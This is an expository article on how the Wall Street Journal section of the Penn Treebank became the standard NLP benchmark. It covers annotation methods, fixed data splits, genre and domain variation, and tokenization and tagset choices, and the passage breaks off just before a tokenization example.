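# The Wall Street Journal Penn Treebank: how it shaped language processing's assumptions about text, and what news-only benchmarks miss

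## The Penn Treebank and how its Wall Street Journal part became the standard test

The Penn Treebank is a corpus, or body of texts, containing several million words of American English, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania annotated for grammar between 1989 and 1996. A treebank is a corpus in which each sentence has a grammatical analysis drawn as a tree. The best-known part of the Penn Treebank, the WSJ section, contains roughly one million parsed (grammatically analysed) words from 1989 *Wall Street Journal* stories. For about two decades, most people who built software to analyse English trained and tested it on the WSJ section. Largely because these stories were so widely used, they shaped working ideas about what a word is, what a sentence is and what ordinary English looks like.

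### What a treebank holds, and how people score systems on it

An annotator does two things to a sentence. She gives every word a tag for its part of speech (noun, verb, preposition and so on), and she groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, until one pair of brackets holds the whole sentence. Here is an invented sentence in the Penn style, with the tags left out:

```
(S (NP Analysts)
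   (VP watched
       (NP the market)
       (PP with
           (NP concern))))
```

S stands for the sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and PP for a prepositional phrase. The nested brackets can be drawn as an upside-down tree. Here *with concern* sits inside the verb phrase, so it describes the watching. If an annotator put it inside the noun phrase, it would describe the market instead, which would make little sense.

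A benchmark is a fixed test set with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A researcher fits a system to one portion of the annotated text, the training set, then runs it on a different portion, the test set, with the annotation hidden. For part-of-speech tagging, the score is accuracy, the share of words that get the right tag. Parsing needs a more elaborate score because a parser (a program that outputs the bracketing) can produce too many phrases or too few.

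Suppose a parser gives the odd reading of the sentence above. Its output has seven phrases, namely the six in the reference tree plus a spurious noun phrase, *the market with concern*. Precision is the share of the output phrases that are right, 6/7 or 86%. Recall is the share of the reference phrases that the parser found, 6/6 or 100%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 12/13 ≈ 92%

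The parser misread the sentence and still scored 92. In real news text, the penalty is even smaller. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Open-Domain Constituency Parsing*, counted 18.3 phrases per sentence in the usual test set, and adding one spurious phrase to 18 correct ones lowers F1 only to 97%. This matters when comparing parsers whose scores differ by half a point.

### Why the project began, and how the annotators worked

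Older parsers relied on grammars that linguists wrote by hand, rule by rule. In *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, the first full account of the Penn Treebank, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) pointed to a growing consensus that extracting information about language automatically from very large corpora would bring faster progress. They hoped annotated text would be useful for building statistical models of grammar, comparing the grammar of speech and writing, and evaluating parsers.

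IBM experts had spent ten years on a grammar for the sentences in the company's computer manuals. Magerman (1995), in *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing*, instead trained a statistical parser, SPATTER, which estimated probabilities from 30,800 sentences from such manuals. On 1,473 new sentences, 76% of SPATTER's parses had no bracket that conflicted with the reference parse, compared with 69% for IBM's grammar. This approach required sentences that people had already parsed, which annotators at Lancaster University had provided.

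Annotating text from scratch is slow, so the Penn team had a program produce a draft for people to correct. The draft tags came from PARTS, a statistical tagger by Kenneth Church of AT&T Bell Labs. PARTS mistagged 3–5% of words, and converting its tags to Penn's smaller set added about 4 percentage points, so annotators began with 7–9% of the tags wrong. Later taggers built around the Penn tags cut this to 2–6%. To fix a tag, annotators moved the cursor to it and typed the right one. They learned the job in under a month at 15 hours a week, and then got through more than 3,000 words an hour.

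The team tested this arrangement before relying on it. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four 2,000-word texts by hand and corrected the machine's tags on four others. Tagging by hand took 44 minutes per 1,000 words, and correcting took 20. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 7.2% of words when tagging by hand and 4.1% when correcting. Because people who defer to the same machine will agree with each other, comparison with a separately prepared reference version is better evidence of accuracy. Hand taggers differed from the reference on 5.4% of words, and correctors on 4.0%. However, all eight texts came from the Brown Corpus, an older million-word sample of American writing, as did the reference tags and the material on which Church had trained PARTS. The results are therefore weaker evidence about correcting tags on newspaper text, where the team went on to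 use the method most.

Building the trees took longer. Donald Hindle's parser, Fidditch, produced the drafts. It suited this work because it gave only one analysis per sentence and left a phrase unattached when it could not settle the phrase's role. Annotators then used a mouse to move the unattached phrases into place. Working with Fidditch's full output, they handled about 375 words an hour after three weeks and 475 after six. Simplifying the trees on the screen added another 100 to 200 words an hour. Letting annotators skip the distinction between phrases a verb requires and optional ones added 150 to 200 more, and the team found that people could not draw that distinction consistently anyway. After three or four months' experience, annotators worked at speeds from about 750 to well over 1,000 words an hour, and the fastest exceeded 1,500 in bursts. At 750 words an hour, a single pass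 over the parsed Journal stories would take about 1,400 hours.

Because of these time-saving choices, the trees that later parsers had to match partly reflect what annotators could do quickly in a text editor. Marcus and colleagues wrote that they had decided not to ask annotators for distinctions beyond those the parser supplied, and they called their approach to the phrase labels "highly pragmatic".

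The annotations also contain errors. In 1993 the team estimated that about 3% of the tags in the corpus were wrong. Annotators had corrected all the parsed text once, but only the Brown material was then quickly proofread. At about 4,000 words an hour, the proofreaders caught gross errors but had no time to check every prepositional phrase like *with concern*. According to the Penn Treebank Project's release notes for the 1995 edition, a second annotator had by then revised about half of the Journal trees. Apart from technical fixes and a few corrections, the Journal's tags still dated from 1990. SPATTER's tags matched the reference on 96.5% of words, so they already disagreed with it about as often as the reference was estimated to be wrong.

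### What was in the corpus

The project's first phase ended in 1992. The table shows the corpus as of November that year. Tokens are words and punctuation marks, and the last column is each source's share of the parsed text.

| Source | Tagged tokens | Parsed tokens | Share of parsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus | 1,172,041 | 1,172,041 | 40.7% |
| Dow Jones Newswire stories | 3,065,776 | 1,061,166 | 36.8% |
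| Department of Energy scientific abstracts | 231,404 | 231,404 | 8.0% |
| News messages on terrorism in South America (MUC-3) | 111,828 | 111,828 | 3.9% |
| Library of America texts (Twain, Melville, Cather and others) | 105,652 | 105,652 | 3.7% |
| IBM computer manuals | 89,121 | 89,121 | 3.1% |
| Department of Agriculture bulletins | 78,555 | 78,555 | 2.7% |
| Spoken air-travel queries (ATIS) | 19,832 | 19,832 | 0.7% |
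| WBUR radio transcripts | 11,589 | 11,589 | 0.4% |
| Total | 4,885,798 | 2,881,188 | 100% |

The WSJ material consists of stories from the *Journal*, which Dow Jones publishes. A year or so later, Marcus, Kim and colleagues (1994) reported in *Annotating predicate argument structure* that the parsed Dow Jones text came to over 1.6 million words, a figure that is hard to reconcile with the table.

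The mixture is broad, but nobody designed it to be representative. A footnote in the 1993 paper explains that some linguists reserve the word "corpus" for texts gathered according to a set of design principles, and use "collection" for texts gathered more opportunistically. By that standard, the footnote acknowledges, the raw materials of the Penn Treebank "form a collection". The Brown Corpus is the exception within the treebank, since its compilers set out to sample American writing across many genres (kinds of text defined by purpose and situation, such as the news report, the review or the letter).

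In 1992, the treebank held more parsed Brown text than parsed *Journal* text. Its builders were partly responsible for the narrowing to the *Journal* that followed. Users had asked for richer trees that would show who did what to whom, so that a program could recover the same relation between Chris and the ball from *Chris threw the ball* and *the ball was thrown by Chris*. The 1995 release provided these trees only for a million words of the *Journal* and about 5,000 words of air-travel queries. Brown was on the same disc, but in the older, sparser style, so anyone who wanted a large amount of text with the richer annotation had to use the *Journal*.

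That constraint eased in 1999, when Marcus, Santorini and colleagues released Brown text with the new kind of tree in *Treebank-3*. Yang and colleagues count 24,243 sentences and about 459,000 tokens in it, drawn from popular lore, biography, humour and several sorts of fiction. Parser builders could now train and test on a mixture, but Yang and colleagues observed in 2022 that most work still trained on the financial news. The organisers of the CoNLL shared tasks (yearly competitions run alongside a conference on language learning) also kept to the *Journal*. When they needed English data for another style of grammatical analysis, they had only the *Journal* texts converted, according to ÚFAL, a computational linguistics institute in Prague. The treebank's builders had made the *Journal* the easiest part to use, but users went on treating it as the whole treebank for decades after they had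 an alternative.

### How researchers came to have the *Journal*'s text

Digital text was scarce in the 1980s, and publishers had little reason to give it away. Mark Liberman, who then headed linguistics research at Bell Labs, describes in Language Log's *Thanks, Bill Dunn!* (2009) how he got text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Bill Dunn, who ran information services at Dow Jones, came to AT&T in the mid-1980s to discuss delivering news over networks. Liberman argued that the best way to get the search and presentation tools Dunn wanted was to give researchers a large body of *Journal* text. Dunn agreed, and his technicians sent a few cartons of magnetic tape. Liberman had to strip out instructions for an old typesetting machine before he could read the text. As far as he knows, Dow Jones kept no record of the release. Around 1992, he asked for more text for a project of DARPA (the US Defense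 Department's research agency). Dunn's successors were appalled to learn how much Dunn had released "on a handshake". They supplied more, though Liberman thinks his side paid for it this time.

The Association for Computational Linguistics made the tapes available to laboratories through its Data Collection Initiative, which it had founded to distribute text for research at cost and without royalties. Liberman was the chairman, and the members included Mitchell Marcus, the head of the treebank project. The readme for the initiative's first CD-ROM (ACL Data Collection Initiative, 1991) lists *Journal* text from 1987 to 1989, a Collins dictionary, the Energy Department abstracts and early treebank material. Users had to sign a promise to use the data only for research and not to pass it on, but they could make commercial use of statistical tables or grammar rules derived from the text.

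DARPA, which helped pay for the treebank, also used the *Journal* in its speech programme. *The Design for the Wall Street Journal-based CSR Corpus* (Paul and Baker, 1992) describes a plan for 400 hours of recordings, mostly of people reading *Journal* paragraphs aloud, and 47 million words of *Journal* text for estimating which words tend to follow which. Paul and Baker set aside the treebank's stories for training. The newspaper suited speech research poorly because it uses many uncommon names and sentence structures not meant to be read aloud, so they had to filter out paragraphs with rare words or long sentences.

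None of these people claimed that financial news was typical English. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, called the field's notion of standard text "mostly a historical coincidence and motivated largely by availability of resources", and the handshake supports her view.

### How the fixed splits arose

The Penn team chose 2,499 stories for parsing from the 98,732 in the three-year *Journal* collection. The stories are divided into 25 groups, numbered 00 to 24, which researchers call sections, as in "section 23". Users of the treebank decided which sections to treat as test material, since the numbering doesn't mark any for that purpose.

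Magerman trained SPATTER on sections 02 to 21, about 40,000 sentences. He left out 00 and 01 because a separate project was annotating them for coreference (which expressions refer to the same person or thing), and training a parser on those sentences would have given it an unfair advantage on them. He tested on section 00 and kept 01, 22, 23 and 24 for future tests. A year later Collins (1996), in *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies*, kept Magerman's training sections but tested on the 2,416 sentences of section 23. He ran SPATTER on section 23 too, so that the two parsers' scores could be compared, and did all his development on other data. His best model reached 85.3% recall and 85.7% precision, against 84.0% and 84.3% for SPATTER. By 1997 the split had become a convention, and Manning and Carpenter, in *Probabilistic Parsing Using Left Corner Language Models*,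 used the same sections with the remark "As in other recent work".

Other tasks used different splits, usually set by whoever published first. In the table, "development data" means the data researchers use for tuning before the final test.

| Task | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 02–21 | 22 | 23 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 00–18 | 19–21 | 22–24 |
| Chunking (finding simple phrases without a full tree) | 15–18 | none fixed | 20 |
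| Semantic roles, CoNLL 2005 | 02–21 | 24 | 23, plus three Brown files |
| Language modelling, an early version | 00–20 | 21–22 | 23–24 |

The chunking row comes from *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz, 2000), which reused the sections from a 1995 paper on noun phrases. *Probabilistic top-down parsing and language modeling* (Roark, 2001) likewise took its language-modelling split from 1998 work, with 929,564 words for training and 82,430 for testing. The splits for different tasks overlap. Section 20 is the chunking test but belongs to the parsing training set, so a chunker that relies on a standard parser has indirect access to the test answers.

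A fixed split makes scores from 1996 and 2016 comparable, because both refer to the same sentences. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, found that some rankings of taggers changed when they divided the data at random, but researchers have kept using the standard splits through several generations of technology. *Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* (2023) used the tagging and semantic-role splits above, unchanged, to test a chatbot. The standard parsing test set has 56,684 tokens, all from one newspaper in one year.

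### One set of stories, many tasks

Once the stories had syntax trees, adding another layer of annotation was cheaper than starting again with other text. Researchers used the same *Journal* articles for tagging, chunking and parsing, and then for labelling semantic roles, which mark who did what to whom for each verb. Annotators at the Penn Discourse Treebank marked how clauses and sentences relate to each other, for instance as cause or contrast. ISLRN's *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0* (2019) reports over 40,600 relations in the second version and another 13,000 in the third. Researchers also used the stories for language modelling, the prediction of the next word, which needs no annotation. Layering annotations on the same text let researchers study how syntax and discourse interact within a sentence. But success on several of these tasks looks like several separate pieces of evidence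 about English, when all of it comes from the same few thousand articles.

Treebanks in other languages also lean toward news. Universal Dependencies gathers treebanks of many languages under one annotation scheme, and Plank tabulated the kinds of text in its 2016 release for the 39 languages with that information. News appears in 32 of them, and fiction is next, with 16. Seven languages (Arabic, Catalan, Hebrew, Hindi, Hungarian, Latvian and Tamil) have only news. The table records only whether a kind of text is present, not how much of each treebank is news or whether the news came first, and newspapers would be a convenient source in any country, even without Penn's example. The seven languages without news include Ancient Greek, Gothic, Latin and Old Church Slavonic, which had no newspapers. English is also among them because most of its data in that release came from the English Web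 Treebank, a later corpus of weblogs, emails, reviews and similar writing.

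## Genre, domain and the idea of standard English

Once the *Journal* had become the usual test, researchers called other text "out-of-domain", and sometimes "non-standard" or "non-canonical". These labels depend on two assumptions that are harder to defend than they seem: that people can tell when two texts are of the same kind, and that one kind deserves to be the norm.

### Genre, register, style, topic and domain

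Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, gave a genre label to each of the 4,124 files in the British National Corpus, a large sample of British English. He argued that such labels should rest on facts outside the wording, such as a text's audience and purpose. Linguists can then use the labels to study how grammar varies with purpose, which would be circular if the texts had been sorted by grammar.

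In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad use "register" for a variety of language tied to a situation of use, and describe each register by its frequent features. They reserve "genre" for the conventions that shape a whole text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. These conventions may appear only once in a text, whereas register features recur throughout it. Lee treats the two words as two ways of looking at the same texts. Biber used "genre" in his 1988 work but later switched to "register" after concluding that nobody could cleanly separate the terms. People who build parsers seldom try to separate them. Rehbein and Bildhauer (2017), for example, use "genre" in *Data point selection for genre-aware parsing* as a cover term for genre, register, text type and similar notions.

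Style, in Biber and Conrad's usage, reflects the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period, while dialect belongs to a group of speakers. Topic is what a text is about. "Domain" is the loosest of these terms. *Defining Boundaries* (2024) gives its conventional definition in machine translation as "a corpus from a specific source". That suits an engineer who wants to know whether a system trained on one collection of text will work on another. But two sources can differ in topic, genre and formality at once, and the label doesn't show which difference caused a problem. Some translation researchers therefore split domain into provenance (where a text came from), topic and genre. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) points out that provenance may not help by itself, because knowing which customer wrote a sentence is useful only if that customer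 writes in a distinctive way. "Domain" has a different meaning in the British National Corpus, where it refers to a broad subject field.

Ordinary readers don't agree on these categories either. For *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) hired twelve annotators to label 9,124 sentences from the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM), a multi-genre collection of English texts. Three annotators labelled each sentence with one of 11 genres. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for passages of five sentences. The majority choice matched the text's actual source for 68% of sentences and 81% of passages. All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, an understandable choice because it sounds like speech, but it came from a work of fiction.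 Genre is a property of the whole text, and a single sentence, which is all a parser usually handles at once, gives only part of the evidence for it.

### Three hard cases

A film review in the *Journal* and a story about bond prices come from the same source, so anyone who defines domain by source will group them together. They differ in topic and also in genre, because a reviewer evaluates and a reporter recounts. An amateur's web review of the same film matches the *Journal* review in topic and genre, but no editor has checked it. Whether the bond story or the amateur review is better training text for a program that has to handle the *Journal* review depends on the program's job. A program that judges whether the critic liked the film needs other reviews, while one that tags parts of speech may do better with text that shares the newspaper's spelling and punctuation.

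A business story on a blog comes from a different source than a *Journal* article, but it shares the topic and often the genre. A blog is a way of publishing, and people use it for diaries, recipes and stock tips, so calling the story out-of-domain gives little information about its language.

A quarterly report pasted into an email contains two genres. The sentences in the middle are financial reporting, but the greeting and sign-off make the whole text a letter. In Biber and Conrad's terms, these are genre conventions, whereas an analyst can measure register features in any excerpt, and one from the middle would resemble a company report. A parser that takes one sentence at a time would process mostly company prose, but a program that sorts an inbox needs to recognize the letter. Lee allows such texts to belong to more than one genre.

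### The mixture inside the *Journal*

The *Journal* files in the Penn Treebank have no genre labels, and researchers long treated them as a uniform collection of news articles. Webber (2009), in *Genre distinctions for Discourse in the Penn TreeBank*, identified the genres of the 2,159 files that also have discourse annotation, searching their lines for telltale patterns and confirming the results by hand.

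| Class | Files | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| News reports | 1,902 | Includes 80 notices of one to three sentences about appointments and promotions |
| Essays | 104 | Opinion pieces, reviews, editorials, articles from other publications, essays for the paper's centennial |
| Summaries | 55 | Daily and weekly round-ups of markets, interest rates and company filings |
| Letters to the editor | 49 | Some files hold several letters |
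| Corrections | 24 | |
| Wit and short verse | 14 | |
| Quarterly profit reports | 11 | Repeated copies of one introduction, without the company listings |

News reports make up 88% of the files, so "news" is a fair label for most of them. But a parser that its builders say was trained on newswire (edited copy from newspapers and agencies) could have a film review in its training set. Webber doesn't claim that these classes are the only possible ones, or the right ones.

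Webber also compared how writers in each class explicitly link one sentence to the next, whether by opening the second sentence with a conjunction (*And*, *But* or *Or*) or by using an adverb such as *however*. Opening conjunctions account for 50.7% of these links in news reports, 48.3% in essays and 48.4% in summaries, but only 30.6% in readers' letters. Since members of the public wrote the letters, Webber concludes that opening with a conjunction is part of the *Journal*'s house style and not a common feature of modern writing.

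The letters contain only 85 explicit links, 26 of them opening conjunctions, but even in a sample that small, chance would rarely produce a gap of twenty points. A more serious worry is that letters differ from news in purpose as well as authorship, since people write to newspapers to argue. But essays argue too, and they share the journalists' habit, which favours Webber's reading. Counting by sentence complicates that reading. From Webber's totals, about 6.0% of news sentences open with one of these conjunctions, against 7.0% in essays, 3.5% in letters and 2.2% in summaries. Summaries have the lowest rate because they rarely link sentences explicitly. Genre and house style therefore both affect the count, and a program trained on the *Journal* learns the two together.

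In 2009 Webber thought that ignoring the mixture of genres "hasn't really mattered", because people had mainly used the treebank for tools that handle words and single sentences, and greater variety had broadened what those tools covered. Rehbein and Bildhauer's experiment on the German daily *taz* makes this harder to accept. They trained a parser on the paper's ordinary reports, then tested it on articles that the paper's editors had labelled as other genres, keeping the topics within each test set similar. With 380,000 tokens of training text, the parser linked and labelled 93.2% of words correctly in news-agency messages, but only 88.0% in letters and 87.7% in commentaries. A shortage of commentaries in the training text doesn't seem to explain the gap. When they trained the parser on 10,000 tokens from the test genre instead of from reports, its score on commentaries rose only from 78.5%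 to 79.0%, while its score on agency messages also rose, from 85.7% to 86.3%. Some genres are apparently harder to parse whatever the training text, and a newspaper-wide average can hide a spread of more than five points.

### What news leaves out

Registers differ, as Biber and Conrad stress, in how often they use a construction, and rarely in whether they use it at all. News reports contain *I*, *you* and questions, many of them presumably inside quotations. Webber found that quotations are significantly more frequent in news than in the *Journal*'s other genres. Biber and Conrad explain why *I*, *you* and questions are nonetheless scarce in news. In conversation, people address each other and talk about their own lives, so they ask questions and say *I* and *you*. A reporter has no particular reader to question, and her feelings are not normally relevant to the story.

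Imperatives show an even sharper contrast. Silveira and colleagues, who added a layer of grammatical annotation to the English Web Treebank in 2014, called them the most striking difference between web text and newswire and put the gap at two orders of magnitude. *Different Flavors of GUM* (Zeldes and Simonson, 2016) reports the same finding as over 445 times more imperatives in the web corpus than in the *Journal*. A ratio that large implies a very small count in the *Journal*, so a few overlooked examples would change it a good deal, and the looser estimate is safer to rely on.

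Zeldes and Simonson's own data came from an early version of GUM, which held news, interviews, travel guides and how-to guides. Of the 38,000 tokens they used to study tagging, 72% were in declarative sentences, 11% in imperatives, about 4% in questions and about 3% in fragments (sentences without a main verb, such as *The End*). In the how-to guides alone, 33% of tokens were in imperatives.

Rare sentence types can cause more tagging errors than their length would suggest. In *Book a table*, the first word is more often a noun in news, and news sentences seldom start with a bare verb. A statistical tagger that relies on the usual order of tags therefore has little evidence for tagging *book* as a verb. Zeldes and Simonson found that sentence type predicted taggers' errors better than genre did, so part of what researchers call a genre effect may come from a handful of constructions. This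 is useful because adding imperatives to a training set is easier than sampling every genre that uses them.

### Measuring the distance between texts

The simplest measure of distance between two texts is the out-of-vocabulary (OOV) rate, the share of words in one that never occur in the other. In *What to do about bad language on the internet*, Eisenstein (2013) applied this measure to pairs of adjacent words, which also capture some phrasing. He compared the usual *Journal* training sections with tweets, American political blogs and David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*. Each figure below is the percentage of word pairs in the row's text that are missing from the column's text.

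| Text checked | Missing from Penn Treebank | Missing from *Infinite Jest* | Missing from June 2011 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 tweets | 63.9 | 54.0 | – |
| Blog posts | 48.0 | 49.1 | 41.9 |
| Blog comments | 48.4 | 53.0 | 47.4 |
| *Infinite Jest* | 55.5 | – | 49.4 |
| Penn Treebank | – | 71.9 | 72.2 |

The novel covers the tweets better than the newspaper does, although it is only about half as long. Eisenstein was surprised to find that the blog posts were no closer to the Penn Treebank than the readers' comments on them. However, several factors affect these figures. He left names in, so a corpus full of company names will look distant even from prose with similar grammar, and the rate also depends on the size of the other corpus.

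Comparing sequences of part-of-speech tags removes the vocabulary and leaves a rough picture of the grammar. Researchers count each pair of adjacent tags, turn the counts into shares, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all tag pairs of P × log₂(P / Q)

P is a pair's share in the new text and Q its share in the reference text. As a much simplified example, suppose determiner–noun pairs make up 60% of the pairs in news, pronoun–verb pairs 10% and all others 30%, while in text messages the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. The divergence of the messages from the news is 0.3 × log₂(0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(4) + 0.3 × log₂(1) = −0.3 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.5 bits. Identical shares would give zero. Swapping the two texts gives 0.4 bits, so the result depends on which text is the reference.

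Out-of-vocabulary (OOV) rates and tag pairs can disagree about how close a medium is to the *Journal*. Plank tested *Journal*-trained taggers on two collections of tweets and found an OOV rate of 28% in one, about the same as in emails, and 52% in the other. By tag pairs, the first collection was closer to the *Journal* than any other sample she plotted, while the second was far away. Twitter, like blogs, is therefore not a single domain.

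Biber's method uses many more features. The analyst counts dozens in each text (41 in his 1986 study), including pronouns, past-tense verbs, *that*-clauses and hedges, and looks for groups whose frequencies rise and fall together across texts. Each group becomes a dimension on which every text is scored. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) cites Biber's results as evidence that grammar alone, without the words, retains much of the information about a text's function. Lee questions how stable and statistically sound the dimensions are, and how informative Biber's finding is that 29% of official documents belong to a text type called "scientific exposition".

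Grammar is hard to separate from subject matter in practice, because certain genres attract certain topics. Rehbein and Bildhauer plotted samples from *taz* by their tag frequencies, then by their topics, and saw similar trends in both plots. But readers' letters lay near commentaries and documentary articles in the tag plot and near interviews in the topic plot. Vocabulary alone would therefore have been a misleading guide to which articles make good training material for parsing letters.

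### Whose norm?

Plank attributed the *Journal*'s standing to historical accident. In her thought experiment, if language processing had begun only in the last decade, researchers might have started from social media, which is easy to collect in bulk. They would then regard tweets as standard and newswire, with its peculiar headlines, as the "bad language". Eisenstein's figures lend some support to the idea that the *Journal* would seem very strange to researchers used to tweets. Seventy-two per cent of the newspaper's word pairs are missing from the tweets, while 64% of the tweets' word pairs are missing from the newspaper.

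Eisenstein uses "bad language" ironically to mean text that defies researchers' expectations about vocabulary, spelling and syntax. He gives evidence against two common explanations for it. The first is that the writers don't know any better, but he cites a 2009 study by Drouin and Davis, who found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who did and didn't use non-standard words in text messages. The second is that people shortened words to fit Twitter's limit, then 140 characters. In that case the short forms would cluster in messages close to the limit, but in a million tweets, messages containing *bout* averaged 74.5 characters and those containing *about* averaged 88.9. Four other pairs showed the same pattern. He thinks that many such forms signal a tone or a local identity.

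Normalization rewrites non-standard text into the kind of English that software expects. Eisenstein asks whose norm it should follow. *Flvr* could become *flavor* or *flavour*. One widely used data set changes *ain* to *ain't* but not to *isn't*, although *ain't* never occurs in the Penn Treebank. Normalization can also change the meaning. The comedian Sarah Silverman's tweet "Ya ur website suxx bro" mocks the kind of person who ends sentences with *bro*. Changing *bro* to *brother* would lose the joke, and readers might think she meant a sibling or a monk.

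There are still good reasons to start from edited prose. Plank grants that journalists are trained writers who make fewer errors and follow a codified norm. When each word has one spelling, all its occurrences add to the same count, which matters a great deal to a statistical system with only a million words to learn from. Eisenstein had to shorten *coooool* to *coool* before counting words. Complete, carefully checked sentences also fit the categories in an annotation manual better than *smh at your ignorance*, where an abbreviation for "shake my head" acts as a verb phrase. Eisenstein calls the concentration on news "eminently justified on practical grounds".

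There is little evidence for the further argument that annotators agree more on edited text. Zeldes and Simonson compared students' hand tagging with an instructor's corrected version and found 93.5% accuracy on news, 93.6% on interviews, 94.1% on travel guides and 94.3% on how-to guides. These texts came from wikis, where volunteers edit each other's writing, so they are only a mild test of the argument. Plank cites *Non-canonical language is not harder to annotate than canonical language*, a 2015 paper she wrote with colleagues, and argues that text that is hard for software need not be hard for people.

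The practical case supports calling news "standard" in the sense of codified, but it doesn't show that news is ordinary or neutral English, as researchers would need it to be to treat other text as a deviation. A newspaper that uses almost no imperatives and often opens sentences with *But* is one more variety of English, though its spelling is more standard. This distinction matters because, Eisenstein argues, software that works best on standard forms gives them an advantage over the forms that less powerful groups prefer.

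Plank proposes to drop the idea of a centre. She pictures a "variety space" whose dimensions include language, genre, topic, medium and facts about the writer, and treats every data set as a sample from it:

𝒟 ~ P(X, Y | V)

X stands for the texts, Y for their annotations and V for the factors that held when the texts were collected. For the *Journal* stories, V includes American English, 1989, print, finance and professional editing. A domain is then a region in the space of these factors, with typical and marginal members and no sharp border. Plank borrows the idea from Wittgenstein's family resemblance, in which the members of a category overlap in various ways without all sharing one trait.

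The proposal's weakness, which Plank acknowledges, is that nobody knows how many dimensions there are or what they all are. She offers no way to compute a text's position, so the formula can't predict how badly a parser will do on a new email. Its practical value is that it can prompt people who choose test data to ask which dimensions differ between the training and test texts. Training on sections 02–21 and testing on section 23 leaves nearly everything in V unchanged, so even a high score can't show which of those factors the parser depends on.

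## What the corpus counted as a word and a sentence

Researchers who trained and tested parsers on the *Journal* worked with text that people had already divided into words and sentences. The Penn team decided where to make those divisions, which labels a word could have and how much of a phrase's internal structure to mark. They made most of these choices for practical reasons, but the choices suited edited newspaper text better than other kinds of writing.

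### Splitting words

Tokenization cuts running text into the tokens that a system treats as words. Spaces separate most English words, but a contraction such as *won't* contains both a verb and a negation. The compilers of the Brown Corpus kept such forms whole and gave them compound tags, so *I'm* had a pronoun tag joined to a verb tag. Compound tags raised Brown's total from 87 simple tags to 187. Marcus and colleagues allowed no compound tags and instead split contractions and possessives, tagging each part. *Won't* became *wo* (a modal verb) and *n't* (an adverb), and *children's* became *children* and *'s*. The split leaves the odd form *wo* so that *n't* is the same word after *wo*, *did* and *is*.

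The treebank's creators published a script for splitting text into tokens, but it doesn't reproduce their own corpus. Dridan and Oepen (2012), in *Tokenization*, ran it over the raw *Journal* text and got different tokens from the treebank in 3,264 of 49,208 sentences. Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit produced different tokens in 1,781. Many of the script's errors came from splitting numbers at commas and names at ampersands. Other mismatches came from the treebank's treatment of full stops. The treebank nearly always makes a sentence-final stop a separate token, so an abbreviation at the end of a sentence loses its own stop. The exception is *U.S.*, which keeps its stop and is followed by an extra one that the newspaper didn't print.

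Dridan and Oepen wrote rules for these oddities, which reduced the mismatches to 603 sentences. About 200 of the remaining differences came from annotators' manual corrections, which no general rule could predict. Few people had noticed the problem because most taggers and parsers started from the treebank's own tokens, and many researchers didn't know that the raw text existed. Scores obtained this way measure performance on text that has already been divided perfectly.

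### Choosing the tags

Annotators had 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and currency symbols. Other projects had been adding tags to give a separate code to every class of words with its own grammatical behaviour. The London-Lund Corpus of spoken English had 197. Marcus and colleagues used fewer tags because they wanted the corpus for statistical models, which learn by counting. A tagger that estimates how often one tag follows another has 7,569 possible pairs to count with 87 tags, but only 2,304 with 48. Many of the 7,569 would hardly ever occur in a corpus of a few million words, and a model can't estimate much from a handful of examples, a problem known as sparse data.

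Some of the distinctions that the Penn tagset dropped are easy to recover from the word itself. Brown had special tags for the forms of *be*, *do* and *have*, whereas Penn annotators gave *is*, *does* and *has* the same tag as *sings*. Others can be recovered from the tree. Prepositions and subordinating conjunctions share the tag IN, so *before* has the same tag in *before lunch* and *before they ate*, but the tree shows whether a noun phrase or a clause follows. However, a parser that uses tags to build the tree needs this information before the tree exists, and people who run only a tagger have no tree to recover it from.

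The smaller set also reduced inconsistency. Brown's annotators had tagged *here* and *then* sometimes as plain adverbs and sometimes as "nominal" ones, even in identical contexts, so the Penn team merged the two classes. In one case they added a distinction, tagging a verb's bare form as VB in infinitives and commands but as VBP in the present tense. Church's PARTS program did not make this distinction, which was a major source of the errors that annotators had to correct in its drafts. Annotators who couldn't choose between two tags could attach both.

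### What the trees leave out and put in

To save annotators' time, the team did not bracket the words inside a noun phrase up to its main noun. *World oil prices* are oil prices across the world, while *crude oil prices* are the prices of crude oil, but the treebank gives both phrases the same structure. Vadas and Curran, in *Parsing Noun Phrases in the Penn Treebank*, pointed out that no system can learn this difference from identical trees, and added the missing brackets to every ambiguous noun phrase in the treebank.

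The trees also contain symbols that are not in the original text. In *She plans to visit Mexico*, an asterisk before *to visit* stands for the understood subject, the person who would visit. Similar symbols mark the unspoken subject of a command, an omitted *that*, and the place where a word such as *who* or *what* would stand in a plain statement. Fidditch inserted these symbols in its drafts, so keeping them took annotators little work, and they help users work out who did what. However, Petrov and McDonald, in *Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web*, describe leaving them out of parser evaluation as common practice. Under that practice, a parser can get a perfect score on the sentence about Mexico without identifying who would visit.

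### A *Journal* sentence and a restaurant review

Marcus and colleagues took their sample text from a *Journal* story about Japanese managers in Mexico. One sentence in it ends *says Kimihide Takimura, president of Mitsui group's Kensetsu Engineering Inc. unit.* Spaces divide this into 11 pieces, from which the Penn rules make 14 tokens:

```
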